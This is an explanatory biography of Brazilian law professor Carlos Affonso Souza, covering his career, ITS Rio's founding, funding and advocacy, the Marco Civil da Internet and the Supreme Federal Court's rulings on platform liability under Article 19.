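# Carlos Affonso Souza: Brazilian law professor and co-founder of ITS Rio

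## Who is Carlos Affonso Souza, and what has his academic career been?

Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza is a Brazilian law professor who works on civil law and internet law. He teaches at Rio de Janeiro State University (UERJ) and is a co-founder and director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), a research institute on law, technology and public policy. He is also a partner in a law firm and a columnist for UOL, one of Brazil's largest news portals.

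Brazilian legislators and journalists consult him largely because he helped to prepare some of the rules they ask about. With Ronaldo Lemos and Sergio Branco, two fellow law professors, he coordinated the researchers who helped the federal government with the public consultation behind the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 general law on the rights and duties of internet users and providers. In *CLTS welcomes Carlos Affonso Souza, uOttawa's visiting professor*, his hosts at the University of Ottawa in Canada add that Brazil's highest courts have cited his work many times and with approval. They name no cases, and hosts tend to praise their guests. He also describes his part in the consultation in his own accounts of his career, one of them written in about 2010, while the work was still under way.

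Searches for Souza's name often turn up Carlos A. Afonso, a different man. According to GISWatch's *Carlos Afonso*, Afonso studied naval engineering and economics, led the creation of Brazil's first non-profit internet service provider and co-founded the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups. The two are easy to confuse because both have worked with the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), where government, companies, academics and civil society jointly set guidelines for the internet in Brazil. Afonso was one of the committee's founders, and Souza has been a consultant to it.

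### Education

Souza earned his first degree in law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). He then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in civil law at UERJ. "Civil law" here means the law governing relations between private parties, including contracts, property and compensation for harm.

Souza completed his doctorate between the end of 2007 and about 2010. In November 2007 he filed *Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza Statement of Interest* with ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, stating that he had graduated from PUC-Rio, held the master's degree and was finishing the doctorate. A short CV he sent to an ICANN mailing list in about 2010 includes the doctorate among his degrees.

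He was no longer a full-time student by then. In 2007 he was vice-coordinator of the Center for Technology and Society, a research and teaching centre at the Rio law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private institution. He had worked on a study of spam and privacy under Brazilian law, which CGI.br had requested from the centre, in the year before he filed the statement. He was teaching contract law and intellectual property at FGV and contracts at PUC-Rio, and he sat on a Ministry of Justice commission on protecting online shoppers. His doctoral years overlapped with several years of practical work on internet regulation. He was still at FGV in March 2013.

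### Civil liability, and the way from contracts to the internet

Much of Souza's later work depends on civil liability, the duty in private law to compensate someone for harm. It is distinct from criminal punishment, so a court can order a company to pay an injured customer even if nobody has committed a crime.

Legal systems impose this duty on people and companies in two main ways. Under fault-based liability, the injured person must prove that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if it was not at fault, but the injured person must still prove the harm and its connection to the defendant's product or activity.

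Suppose a customer buys an electric kettle, the handle breaks, and boiling water burns her arm. Under a fault-based rule, she would have to show that the manufacturer did something wrong, such as ignoring a failed safety test. This may be difficult because the manufacturer holds the test results. Under a strict rule, she would only need to show that she was burned and that the broken kettle was the cause. The manufacturer could not defend itself by proving that it had been careful.

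Under Brazil's Civil Code of 2002, liability ordinarily depends on fault, but the Consumer Protection Code of 1990 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving, for instance, that the product had no defect or that the customer alone caused the accident. The Civil Code also imposes strict liability on those whose normal activity, by its nature, creates risks for other people. The wording of this last provision leaves room for lawyers to disagree about whether it covers a given new technology.

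A scholar of contracts and liability could easily move into internet law, which raises similar questions. Suppose an anonymous user publishes a humiliating photograph of someone on a website. The victim wants compensation, but the user may be impossible to find, while the company that runs the site is easy to find and able to pay. The question is whether the company should pay only if it behaved badly, perhaps by leaving the photograph up after it learned of the harm, or in every case, because it profits from an activity that exposes people to this risk. A civil lawyer would recognise this as the choice between fault and strict liability, with the added difficulty that somebody other than the defendant did the original damage. Contract law also applies, since the terms of service are a contract that users accept with no chance to negotiate.

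Souza has also supervised research that applies civil law to the internet. Between 2014 and 2016 he co-supervised Chiara de Teffé's master's research in a faculty of private law at UERJ, according to gov.br's *Currículo Lattes* (2023), a copy of her entry in Lattes, the Brazilian state's database of academic CVs. Her dissertation dealt with civil liability and the protection of a person's image on the internet, and its subtitle describes a path from identifying the harm to compensating it. The main supervisor was Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes, a civil law scholar.

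### Teaching at UERJ and PUC-Rio

When Souza visited Canada in 2018, he was teaching contracts, as well as law and technology, and held posts at both UERJ and PUC-Rio. ITS Rio (2020) and ITS Rio's *Professores convidados* (2022) also include legal history among his subjects. Both list the teachers on a postgraduate course in digital law that his two main workplaces, ITS Rio and UERJ, run together, and where he is listed as a guest professor.

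Every recent biography of Souza lists a post at UERJ, and RioMarket, an audiovisual industry event where he has spoken, introduces him as professor of civil law and digital law there. It is less certain that he still teaches at PUC-Rio. He was teaching there by 2007, ITS Rio still listed the post in December 2022, and a career summary he supplied to the legal directory Chambers includes both universities. RioMarket and the World Economic Forum mention only UERJ, but their profiles are a few lines long and speakers' biographies often leave out a second job, so the omission is weak evidence that he has left. It seems safest to describe him as a professor at UERJ who has also taught at PUC-Rio for many years.

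His work with research students at UERJ has extended beyond liability to copyright, and beyond the law faculty. He was among the supervisors and examiners of Klang's (2016) *Crítica cibernética à proteção autoral*, a doctoral thesis in social communication that criticises copyright protection from the standpoint of cybernetics. He had the same kind of role in *As obras artísticas geradas pela inteligência artificial*, a UERJ thesis on whether any of the usual justifications for copyright can support property rights in AI-generated artworks. Some of these justifications are based on natural rights, the idea that authors deserve to own what they have laboured over or what expresses their personality. Others are utilitarian, based on the benefits of copyright for general welfare and culture. The natural-rights justifications are especially hard to apply to an AI-generated image, because it is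 unclear whose labour or personality the image contains.

### Yale, Ottawa and Access

Biographies of Souza regularly mention three foreign affiliations, and they can give the impression of a larger academic career abroad than he has had.

His longest-lasting affiliation is with the Information Society Project, a centre at Yale Law School that studies law and new information technologies. Biographies differ on his title there. The University of Ottawa's *Carlos Affonso Souza* (2018), which announced a lecture he gave in October of that year, describes him as an "Affiliated Fellow". ITS Rio described him in Portuguese as a visiting researcher in May 2020 and again in December 2022. In undated profiles, the World Economic Forum uses "Affiliated Fellow", and Chambers and RioMarket use "affiliated researcher". The profile from DataGuidance, a data protection information service, describes the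 role as past, saying he "has been a visiting researcher".

These titles seem to be different people's translations of one loose, continuing connection. That is a simpler explanation than successive appointments, which would have taken him from affiliated fellow to visiting researcher after 2018 and then back to an affiliation. The two Portuguese entries support it. They are more than two years apart but identically worded, so the later one looks like a copy of the earlier and is poor evidence of a new stay at Yale in 2022. "Affiliated fellow" is the safer term. Such fellows normally keep their main job elsewhere and take part in a centre's research from a distance, and none of the biographies mentions a teaching post at Yale.

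The World Economic Forum and Chambers both call Souza a visiting professor at the University of Ottawa's law school, which may suggest a regular appointment. The university describes a residency in September 2018, at the invitation of Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of its Centre for Law, Technology and Society. The university's research office paid for it under a programme for visiting researchers. The residency was meant to prepare joint Canadian and Brazilian research projects and give students a view of technology from the Global South. Souza was also due to join a workshop with researchers and graduate students on accountability and governance on the internet.

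The visit included a public lecture on elections and online disinformation. The University of Ottawa first announced it for 26 September and then scheduled it for 1 October, six days before the first round of Brazil's presidential election. The headline of the university's notice used the title "visiting professor", but this referred to a short stay in 2018, and there is no sign of a continuing post.

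His remaining affiliation is a policy fellowship at Access, the international digital rights organisation now called Access Now. ITS Rio listed it in the same entry in May 2020 and December 2022, and it also appears in his DataGuidance profile. The University of Ottawa left it out of a much fuller biography in 2018. The use of the organisation's old name suggests that the fellowship began some years before 2020 and that later biographies copied the entry. A policy fellow advises an organisation on the positions it takes, so the role is more a part of his advocacy than of his university career.

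Souza has also held elected and organisational positions in international internet governance. From 2008 or 2009 he represented non-commercial users on the ICANN council that develops policy for generic domain names such as .com, and in 2010 he represented South America on the executive committee of those users' group. At the time of the Ottawa visit he was leading the secretariat of the Global Network of Internet & Society Research Centers, whose members include centres at Harvard, Oxford and MIT. The network has since grown to more than 100 centres, and the World Economic Forum lists him as a member of the network's executive committee. These posts involved more sustained work than the Ottawa title did, although short biographies often omit them.

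### Other work

Outside the universities, Souza has been a member of the copyright commission of the Rio de Janeiro section of the Brazilian Bar Association since 2007. By about 2010 he was also helping to lead the adaptation of Creative Commons licences to Brazil. Authors use these standard licences to let others reuse their work on stated conditions.

According to the CV he sent to the ICANN list, Souza was project lead for the Brazilian Internet Observatory, which FGV's centre and CGI.br ran jointly. By 2018 he was advising CGI.br as a consultant on internet governance and regulation, and the later biographies describe him as a consultant to the observatory. He also reaches an audience outside the profession through his column for UOL, which RioMarket mentions.

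He also practises law as a partner at Rennó Penteado Sampaio Advogados, which opened in 2017, and leads its technology team with Lemos, Branco and others. According to the directory Legal 500, the team advises large technology companies and start-ups, and its regulatory work covers AI, disinformation, content moderation, neural data and cryptocurrency. Chambers, another directory, highlights the firm's advice on bills about online betting, the internet and AI, and cites its help to Instituto Unibanco with a project on AI in education policy in the state of Espírito Santo. It ranks Souza in its third band for technology and its fourth for data protection, where the first band is the highest, and notes his long experience of drafting bills.

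Readers of Souza's views on regulation have reason to check in which capacity he is speaking. He comments as a professor and columnist on rules for platforms and AI, while his firm is paid to advise companies that would have to follow them. In 2023 he also spoke in the Senate on behalf of Abranet, a trade association of internet companies. These ties do not make his arguments wrong, and lawyers in Brazil commonly combine teaching with practice.

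## How did ITS Rio begin, and what does he do there?

ITS Rio grew out of the work of a university research centre where Souza had spent several years. In the career summary he supplied to Chambers, he says he helped create and coordinate one of Brazil's first research centres on law and the internet. He does not name the centre, but it is almost certainly the Center for Technology and Society at FGV's law school in Rio, where he was vice-coordinator in 2007.

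### The centre at FGV

Populer's directory entry *Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV)* dates the centre's opening to 2003. According to WordDisk's *Ronaldo Lemos*, Lemos founded it and directed it until 2013. That page is a weak source because it copies an older Wikipedia article, but Souza's recollection fits the starting date. In ITS Rio's annual report, *Relatório Anual 2016* (2016), he wrote that he and his colleagues began in 2003 with copyright. Working with Creative Commons licences taught them that authors could protect their rights and still give the public access to knowledge.

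Souza therefore probably worked with the centre from 2003 to 2013, although the firm evidence covers only the later years.

In the statement he filed with ICANN in 2007, Souza listed the centre's main subjects as intellectual property, privacy and internet governance. He had also joined a group on an "Internet Bill of Rights" at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. He was helping to launch an International Cyberlaw Clinic, in which law schools from several countries would study internet governance together.

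By early 2016, ITS Rio had published work on some of these interests, including a study of Brazil's fight against spam, which he had earlier researched for CGI.br. It had also published a Portuguese edition of an internet human rights charter written by a coalition that had grown out of the "Bill of Rights" group.

### The founding of ITS Rio

Lemos, Branco and Souza founded ITS Rio in 2013, and the institute held its first public debate that December. All three signed its 2016 annual report as "founder and director", and nobody else on the report's list of 23 team members has that title.

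Their reasons for leaving FGV are less clear. Lemos wrote in the annual report that the institute had consolidated and extended more than ten years of its founders' work, but he did not mention FGV or explain the move. The dates suggest that the three left at about the same time. Branco taught at the law school from 2006 to 2013, according to the University of Geneva's *Sérgio Branco*, and Lemos stopped directing the centre in the same year.

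The FGV centre stayed open after its leaders left and started ITS Rio. FGV Direito Rio's *Center for Technology and Society* describes current research on AI, data protection and platform regulation, subjects that largely overlap with ITS Rio's. The two organisations still have some contact, since ITS Rio lists FGV among the universities where its professors and researchers work.

The main change was in legal form. The old centre belonged to a law school, while Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* describes the new institute as a non-profit association organised as an independent think tank. Such an association answers to its own board and has to raise its own money.

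ITS Rio's stated mission is to help Brazil and the Global South respond "creatively and appropriately" to digital technology. It publishes research, teaches, and lobbies for policies that protect privacy, free expression and access to knowledge. The institute also has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets it attend some UN meetings and submit statements.

### Souza's position

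Souza's current title is director, according to RioMarket, the World Economic Forum and his Chambers entry. The World Economic Forum's *Fabro Steibel* lists Steibel, a communications scholar who works on open government, as the executive director.

Of the other two founders, Lemos is the institute's chief scientist, and Branco (full surname Branco Júnior) has acted as its legal representative. Branco signed the *Carta de Manifestação de Interesse* (2023), the institute's letter asking to take part in that year's CGI.br elections. He also edits the books that come out of the postgraduate course.

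It is unclear from the title "director" which staff or subjects Souza is responsible for. The annual report offers a small clue, since Souza introduced the projects, while Branco wrote the report's introduction and Lemos its closing essay on the future. Souza explained that the institute's job was to turn an idea into a project, and that each project brought in new partners and researchers. He also wrote that the founders had travelled as far as Hong Kong, Rome and Hyderabad to discuss the Marco Civil. His other documented work for the institute is mainly teaching and representing it in an international network.

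### Public participation and advocacy

In his introduction, Souza gave the most space to Mudamos ("We change"), a website for public debate on policy that the institute launched in 2015. He presented it as a continuation of the Marco Civil consultation, which had persuaded the founders that laws improve when people with different knowledge and opinions help write them.

Mudamos worked in rounds. In each one, anyone could register and comment on a subject for a fixed period. The institute's staff and an outside specialist then analysed the comments and wrote recommendations, which the institute planned to deliver to the relevant public officials. An ombudsperson and a transparency committee oversaw the process.

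In its first year the site held debates on political reform and on public security, and the institute published a report on each. Only about 2,500 people registered, in a country of some 200 million, and they were probably not typical voters. According to the annual report, the project's Facebook page reached more than 1.5 million profiles, but this counts people who may have seen a post, and few of them can have taken part. The institute later turned Mudamos into a tool for signing citizens' bills electronically. Brazil's constitution allows citizens to propose a law if enough voters sign it, and collecting signatures on paper is slow.

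The institute also challenges regulators directly. In June 2015 the telecommunications agency, Anatel, was considering whether to block mobile phones that it had not certified. ITS Rio filed a study against the plan together with Access Now. The study made two main arguments:

- **Privacy.** To find uncertified phones, the system would check the identification number of every handset. This would create an enormous database that the state could use for mass surveillance.
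- **Access.** Many poorer Brazilians went online only by phone, so blocking their handsets would cut them off from the internet.

Anatel replied formally to the study, saying that it was still considering the matter and would inform users before acting. The study gained publicity but did not stop the policy, and Anatel began blocking irregular phones in stages in 2018. The annual report credits the study to the institute as a whole, so Souza's contribution is unknown.

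### Teaching

Souza's role is clearer in the postgraduate course in digital law, which he teaches on. ITS Rio's partners in the course are UERJ and CEPED, a legal education centre linked to the university. The course's academic coordinator is Chiara de Teffé, a former student of Souza's.

The course produces books of its students' work, which anyone can download free under a Creative Commons licence. Branco and Teffé (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial e Sociedade Conectada*, collected 18 chapters by students, ten of them on AI. One student examined whether developers can lawfully train AI on personal data copied from websites, another classified the kinds of harm that AI incidents cause, and a third studied the copyright provisions of Bill 2338/2023, the proposed general law on AI.

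Elmano Rodrigues Pinheiro Filho, who wrote the book's first chapter, is an engineer who has worked as a regulation specialist at Anatel since 2005. His chapter is about which public authority should supervise AI in Brazil, a decision that could affect his employer. Through students like him, the institute's teaching reaches officials who may one day apply the rules. The chapters are not a guide to Souza's opinions, since he did not edit the book and its editors state that the views in it belong to the students.

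ITS Rio had already been teaching with UERJ for some years. Since 2014 the two have worked with Harvard Law School to offer CopyrightX, a twelve-week online course on American copyright law in which the institute's staff teach live classes. In 2015 they worked with Sciences Po, a university in Paris, to add a course on intellectual property for master's students.

The institute also brings foreign researchers to Brazil. In 2014 and 2015 it received 13 for four weeks each and introduced them to politicians, companies and civil society groups in Rio, São Paulo and Brasília. One of the 2015 visitors was Florian Martin-Bariteau, then at the University of Montreal, who hosted Souza in Ottawa three years later.

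### The Global Network of Centers

Since 2012, the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers (NoC) has linked institutes that study the internet through law and social science. Its members include the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute in Berlin, the Nexa Center in Turin, the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore and a centre in Egypt that studies access to knowledge.

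The network's members do comparative research, with each centre describing its own country's law and practice. The network's first project aimed at policymakers began in 2014 and examined the liability of intermediaries, the companies that carry or host what other people publish. ITS Rio contributed a case study. The subject was relevant to Brazil, which adopted new rules on it that year in the Marco Civil, and close to Souza's field of civil liability.

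According to the 2016 annual report, ITS Rio holds the seat on the network's executive committee, so Souza probably sits there as its representative. The committee guides a voluntary association of research centres and cannot make rules for the internet. The institute benefits from contacts and joint projects, which give a small Brazilian organisation a regular place in discussions that American and European universities often lead.

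In November 2017, ITS Rio and the Berkman Klein Center hosted the network's Global Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion in Rio. The participants discussed who was likely to benefit from AI and who might be left out, particularly in poorer countries and among marginalised groups. The network continued to work on the subject after the symposium, and the World Economic Forum's profile of Souza lists "AI and Inclusion" among its projects, along with work on the ethics of digitalisation.

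ITS Rio has continued to publish on AI under its own name. Its *Reports* include studies of AI in the Brazilian courts and of what Brazil could learn from European regulation, along with a design for a Brazilian institute for AI safety and opportunities.

### Funding

The 2016 annual report lists forty "funders and partners", including Google Brasil, Facebook, the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations, the World Bank, CGI.br and several universities. The list does not separate funders from partners or give amounts, so it is unclear which of the forty gave money and which only helped to organise an event.

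This matters when a partner has a commercial interest in the institute's work. Mercado Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency exchange, is on the list, and one of its executives spoke at the institute's debate on Bitcoin in April 2014. In 2015 the institute ran a series of events and an online course to explain Bitcoin to the public. The exchange may or may not have paid for any of this. The same uncertainty applies to Google and Facebook, whose legal duties in Brazil depend partly on laws that ITS Rio tries to influence.

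ITS Rio set out the safeguards for its independence in *ITS's Guidelines and Independence* (2017). No funder may provide more than 20% of the total budget or interfere in projects or their results. Board members are unpaid, and an international firm audits the accounts every year. The institute adds that a significant and growing share of its income comes from its own courses. The document is a general policy statement, not a reply to any particular critic.

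The 20% limit protects against dependence on one donor, since the institute could survive losing a fifth of its income. It protects less well against dependence on one industry, because three technology companies could each give 20% and together supply most of the budget. Outsiders would need yearly accounts to check for this, but the only annual report on the institute's English-language reports page is the 2016 report, which has no income figures.

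The grants with known amounts come from foundations. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS)* lists $575,000 from Luminate in 2017 and $900,000 in 2019. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, established Luminate as a philanthropic organisation, so this money comes from a technology fortune but not from a company that ITS Rio's proposals would regulate.

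The Rockefeller Foundation's *Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro* records a further $275,000 grant to spread the use of quadratic voting from November 2022 to July 2024. Each voter receives a fixed number of credits, and the number used on an option is the square of the votes cast for it, so one vote uses one credit, two use four and three use nine. Voters can thus show how strongly they feel, but each extra vote for an option uses more credits than the last. The foundation gave another $167,900 from October 2023 for a debate on "technodiversity", the idea that technology and its regulation should reflect local values and cultures.

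The institute's connections with industry go beyond money. It worked with Abranet, the trade association Souza had spoken for in the Senate, to coordinate the public consultation for an AI law that the state of Goiás approved in May 2025. Lemos led the drafting. The 2017 safeguards apply to the institute's funders but do not mention the clients of Rennó Penteado Sampaio, the law firm where all three founders also work.

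## What has he contributed to Brazilian internet law?

Souza's main contribution to Brazilian internet law is his work on the Marco Civil da Internet. He helped run the public consultation behind it, and he has since explained and defended the law in books, articles and presentations to Congress. Much of this writing concerns Article 19, the rule on when platforms must pay for harm caused by their users' posts. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court, ruled Article 19 partly unconstitutional.

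### How the Marco Civil was made

The Marco Civil began as a reaction to a cybercrime bill. *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (Souza, Steibel and Lemos, 2017) reports that the bill would have allowed prison sentences of up to four years for bypassing the protection on a mobile phone or copying songs from a CD to another device. Opponents nicknamed it "Digital AI-5", after a decree the military dictatorship had used to restrict fundamental rights, and 150,000 people signed a petition against it.

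Lawyers had not yet settled much simpler questions. ITS Rio's *Law and Internet in Brazil* (2018) gives the example of a YouTube video of the television presenter Daniella Cicarelli. People could not agree on who was responsible for the upload, so it made little sense to start with criminal penalties. In May 2007, Lemos proposed in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* that Brazil instead write a civil framework for the internet, a "marco civil".

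The federal government adopted the idea in 2009, when President Lula told a free software forum that Brazil did not need a criminal law for the internet. The Ministry of Justice invited a group of experts to help it design a consultation, which had two rounds:

- **October to December 2009.** Participants discussed a list of topics and principles, and left more than 800 comments. The experts and ministry staff read each one and used the main trends to write a draft.
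- **April to May 2010.** Participants commented on the draft article by article, leaving about 1,200 comments.

Anyone could read the comments, including those from companies that would normally have sent their requests straight to congressmen's offices. Much of the process was improvised. The organisers first thought 30 days would be enough, then found the longest and most formal contributions arrived just before the deadline. They also let people vote on comments, but early comments collected more votes because they had been on the site longer, so the team could not use the votes as a ranking.

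The government took more than a year to send the bill to Congress, partly because the new president, Dilma Rousseff, had changed the ministers. It arrived in August 2011 and stalled over copyright and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies had spied on Brazil, and Rousseff's government made the bill part of its response, although little of the text dealt with espionage.

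Legislators then added provisions on personal data and left copyright for a separate reform. The government also proposed requiring foreign companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but dropped the idea after critics warned that it would fragment the internet. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed the bill on 25 March 2014, and the Senate followed on 22 April. Rousseff signed it the next day at NETmundial, an international conference in Brazil on internet governance.

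### Who did what

Lemos supplied the idea and the name, and he directed FGV's Center for Technology and Society during the consultation. The ministry was in charge of the process, and the government decided what went to Congress. Alessandro Molon, a deputy from Lula's Workers' Party, joined after the consultation had ended. As the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, he was responsible for reporting on it and negotiating its text.

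The FGV centre's work came after Lemos's proposal and before Molon's negotiations. According to Fundação Konrad Adenauer's *A legislação e a internet* (2015), the ministry's office for legislative affairs began writing the draft with the centre in 2009. The centre's law school, FGV Direito Rio, gives the same account in a legal petition. The school has an interest in claiming credit, but the German foundation has no obvious reason to exaggerate the centre's role.

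Souza, Lemos and Branco coordinated the centre's researchers. The outside experts helped plan the consultation, analyse the comments and turn them into a draft. Souza helped prepare the Marco Civil, but the 2017 article does not identify which of its authors worked on which clauses, so there is not enough evidence to call him the author of the law or of Article 19.

### The data protection law

Souza's part in the LGPD, Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, is less certain. The Ministry of Justice held online consultations on drafts of it in 2011 and 2015. In the career summary he supplied to Chambers, Souza says he also helped coordinate the researchers who assisted with the public consultation for this law, but he does not say which one. The claim is plausible, since the 2011 consultation used the same government website as the Marco Civil, but it relies on his own account.

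When legislators added data protection to the Marco Civil in 2013, they copied provisions from the unfinished data protection draft, including one that required companies to get express consent before collecting personal data. They did not copy all of the draft's exemptions from this requirement. In published work, Souza and colleagues welcomed the new protection but thought that such gaps would make the provisions harder to interpret and enforce.

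### How Article 19 worked

Suppose a user of a social network writes that a dentist is practising without a licence. The claim is false, and patients begin to cancel their appointments. Under Article 19 as Congress passed it, the platform's position would have been as follows:

1. **The post appears.** The user who wrote it is liable to the dentist. The platform is not.
2. **The dentist complains to the platform.** The platform may delete the post under its own rules, or it may refuse. It owes her no compensation in either case.
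3. **The dentist goes to court.** A judge finds the post unlawful and orders the platform to remove it. The order has to identify the post clearly, usually by its web address. The platform still owes nothing for the time the post has already been online.
4. **The platform responds to the order.** If it removes the post by the deadline, it is not liable. If it disobeys, it must compensate the dentist.

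The court therefore did not ask whether the platform had handled her complaint carelessly. It only asked whether the platform had obeyed the order.

The rule had two exceptions. Under Article 21 of the same law, a platform became liable for intimate images published without consent if it ignored a private complaint from the victim (Massaro and Reis, 2025, *From Shield to Scrutiny*). The other exception was copyright, which Congress had left to a future law.

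### The case for the rule and the case against it

Article 19 reversed the position in the 2010 draft that Souza's team had helped to write. The draft made a platform liable if it ignored a private complaint. It was based mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American copyright law, but gave some extra protection to the user who had written the post. Newspaper editorials and participants in the consultation objected that the rule would take decisions about speech away from judges, and the final text required a court order.

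Souza and colleagues present the change as evidence that the consultation was open. It is fairly good evidence, because the comments altered one of the most important clauses in the bill. But technology companies also took part, and they had an obvious interest in a rule that reduced their liability.

The paper's main argument for Article 19 is about incentives. A platform that may have to pay compensation after a complaint takes a risk by leaving the post online but loses very little by deleting it. It will tend to delete whatever people complain about, including an honest restaurant review or a photograph that somebody merely dislikes. Private companies would then decide what is lawful, which the paper argues is a job for judges.

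They used the same argument in 2016 against a proposal from a parliamentary inquiry into cybercrime. The proposal would have given platforms 48 hours to remove any content allegedly identical to a post that a court had found unlawful. Their objection was that people would disagree about what counted as identical, and that platforms would delete content whenever they were unsure.

The main objection to Article 19 is that victims wait too long for a remedy. The dentist may lose her patients before a judge reads her case, and the platform has no financial reason to help her sooner. *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, the STF's summary of its 2025 ruling, describes two such cases.

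In the first case, someone created a fake Facebook profile in the name of a person who had no account, and used it to insult others. The victim reported the profile through Facebook's reporting tool, but Facebook left it up. Facebook removed the profile only after a court order, then argued that Article 19 protected it from paying compensation because it had obeyed the order. In the second case, users of Orkut, an older social network, set up a community to mock a teacher, calling her "ugly" and "unbearable". Orkut reviewed her complaint and refused to act.

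Defenders of Article 19 can answer that it let judges order removal before a case ended, and that platforms were always free to act on a complaint. Early orders shorten the wait, but victims still have to find a lawyer or a small claims court and begin a case. Congress accepted the objection for intimate images, where the harm is immediate and the platform can usually recognize the problem without a court.

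Souza's argument is strongest for posts like the one about the dentist, because a platform cannot easily find out whether she has a licence. It is weaker for the fake profile, because Facebook could have asked both sides for proof of identity, and a mistaken removal would have silenced little legitimate speech.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 26 June 2025 the STF decided by eight votes to three that Article 19 gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. It kept the provision's court-order rule for some content and set new rules for the rest, which apply until Congress passes a law on the subject.

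| Content or service | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other offences against honour | If it disobeys a court order, as before |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts, and fake accounts | If it leaves the content up after a private complaint |
| Illegal content in paid advertising, or spread by bots | Even without a complaint, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
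| A fixed list of very serious crimes, including terrorism, crimes against democracy, incitement to suicide and child sexual abuse material | If it lacked adequate measures to prevent or remove such content |
| Email, closed online meetings and private messages | If it disobeys a court order, as before |
| Online marketplaces | According to the Consumer Protection Code |

For the serious crimes, one missed post is not enough to show that a platform's measures were inadequate, but the platform can still be liable for that post if it ignores a complaint. The court also ruled out strict liability under the new rules.

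The dentist would still need a court order, since the post about her is defamatory. But once she had one, every social network would have to remove identical copies when notified, without a new court decision. This is close to the proposal that Souza and his co-authors had criticised, though without the 48-hour deadline. The victim of the fake profile would no longer need a court order.

The court revised these rules a year later, after appeals asking it to clarify them. Coutinho (2026) reported in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras* that the judges approved the new version unanimously on 17 June 2026 and made it final at once. Judge Dias Toffoli led the work on the consolidated text, *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, which gave platforms 60 days to introduce the measures against very serious crimes.

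The revision also added a defence for a platform that leaves content up after a complaint: it can avoid liability if it shows that it examined the content carefully and had reasonable doubt that the content was illegal. This answers part of Souza's argument about incentives, because a platform no longer has to delete every doubtful post to be safe. But it still has to pay for the examination, and a court may later disagree with its conclusion. The incentive to delete is stronger for the listed serious crimes, because a platform owes the user no compensation if a judge restores a post that it wrongly removed as one of these crimes.

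ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023) is an unofficial transcript of the second day of the court's March 2023 public hearing in the case, and does not set out the institute's own position. The 2017 article remains the clearest statement of Souza's view before the ruling. Its reasoning supports the court's decision on defamation but counts against the wider use of private complaints.

It is unclear what Souza thinks of the result. He writes a column on such subjects, so he has probably commented on it. His opinion may have changed in the eight years between the article and the ruling.

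### His publications

Souza has written about the Marco Civil in English and Portuguese. *Understanding Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (Souza, Viola and Lemos, 2015) introduces the law to foreigners, with chapters on the consultation, data protection and platform liability, and some views from the United States. He also wrote the chapter on liability in *Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (2018), an English collection from ITS Rio. *Marco civil da Internet* (Souza and Lemos, 2016) covers the law in Portuguese.

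In 2014 he published a chapter on how Brazilian courts had treated internet companies before the Marco Civil and what the new law would change. He later coordinated *Marco Civil da Internet*, a volume of commentary on court decisions, with Lemos and Celina Bottino. Its contributors include his former student Chiara de Teffé.

Souza repeatedly argues that a free internet needs law. His *Como o Marco Civil da Internet impulsiona a inovação?* credits the Marco Civil, alongside the more familiar apps and young entrepreneurs, with helping innovation in Brazil. The 2017 article adds that such laws should state principles and avoid detailed rules for particular technologies, because such rules soon go out of date. Its example is the 2016 cybercrime inquiry, which wanted courts to be able to block foreign websites and apps that spread illegal material. After courts had blocked WhatsApp in Brazil,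 the inquiry added a last-minute exemption for messaging apps. The article raises the concern that Congress would keep amending the law for each popular new service.

In *Marco Civil da Internet*, a set of slides for the Chamber of Deputies in 2015, Souza argued against blocking websites for copyright infringement. He said that blocking them would violate net neutrality and damage privacy.

The 2017 article also defends the role of judges in privacy cases. The cybercrime inquiry had considered letting investigators obtain users' IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices online, without a court order. Souza and his co-authors objected that the investigators seeking the evidence would also decide whether they needed it. The inquiry could not agree on the measure and recommended further study.

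Souza also wrote about how fragile the new law was. *Marco Civil da Internet*, which he wrote with Konopacki, compared the law's first two years to a child's "terrible twos", a difficult stage that can shape what follows. By 2016 Congress had suspended Rousseff from office, and the 2017 article warned that her opponents might treat the law as a product of her government and rewrite it.

That article also acknowledges the limits of public consultation. Online consultations attract a small share of the population, and ministers and legislators still make the final decisions. Congress changed parts of the Marco Civil's text without properly explaining why it was departing from the consultation's results. The authors had helped run the process they were assessing, so these admissions are more persuasive than their praise for it.

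## What does he argue about AI regulation and liability for AI harms?

In 2018 Souza told Brazilian legislators that existing law already offered important elements for dealing with harm caused by AI. In 2023 he commented on a bill for a general AI law, and much of his criticism concerned how it described the people and companies involved. He did not say on either occasion whether liability for AI should be strict or based on fault.

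### Robots as legal persons

*Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal* (2018), which Souza wrote with Danilo Doneda, Laura Schertel Mendes and Norberto Andrade, examines how AI affects personal autonomy. Doneda and Mendes were data protection scholars who later sat on the Senate commission of jurists that drafted Bill 2338/2023. Andrade worked on privacy and public policy at Facebook, which the article discloses. The article does not attribute sections to individual authors, so its positions belong to all four.

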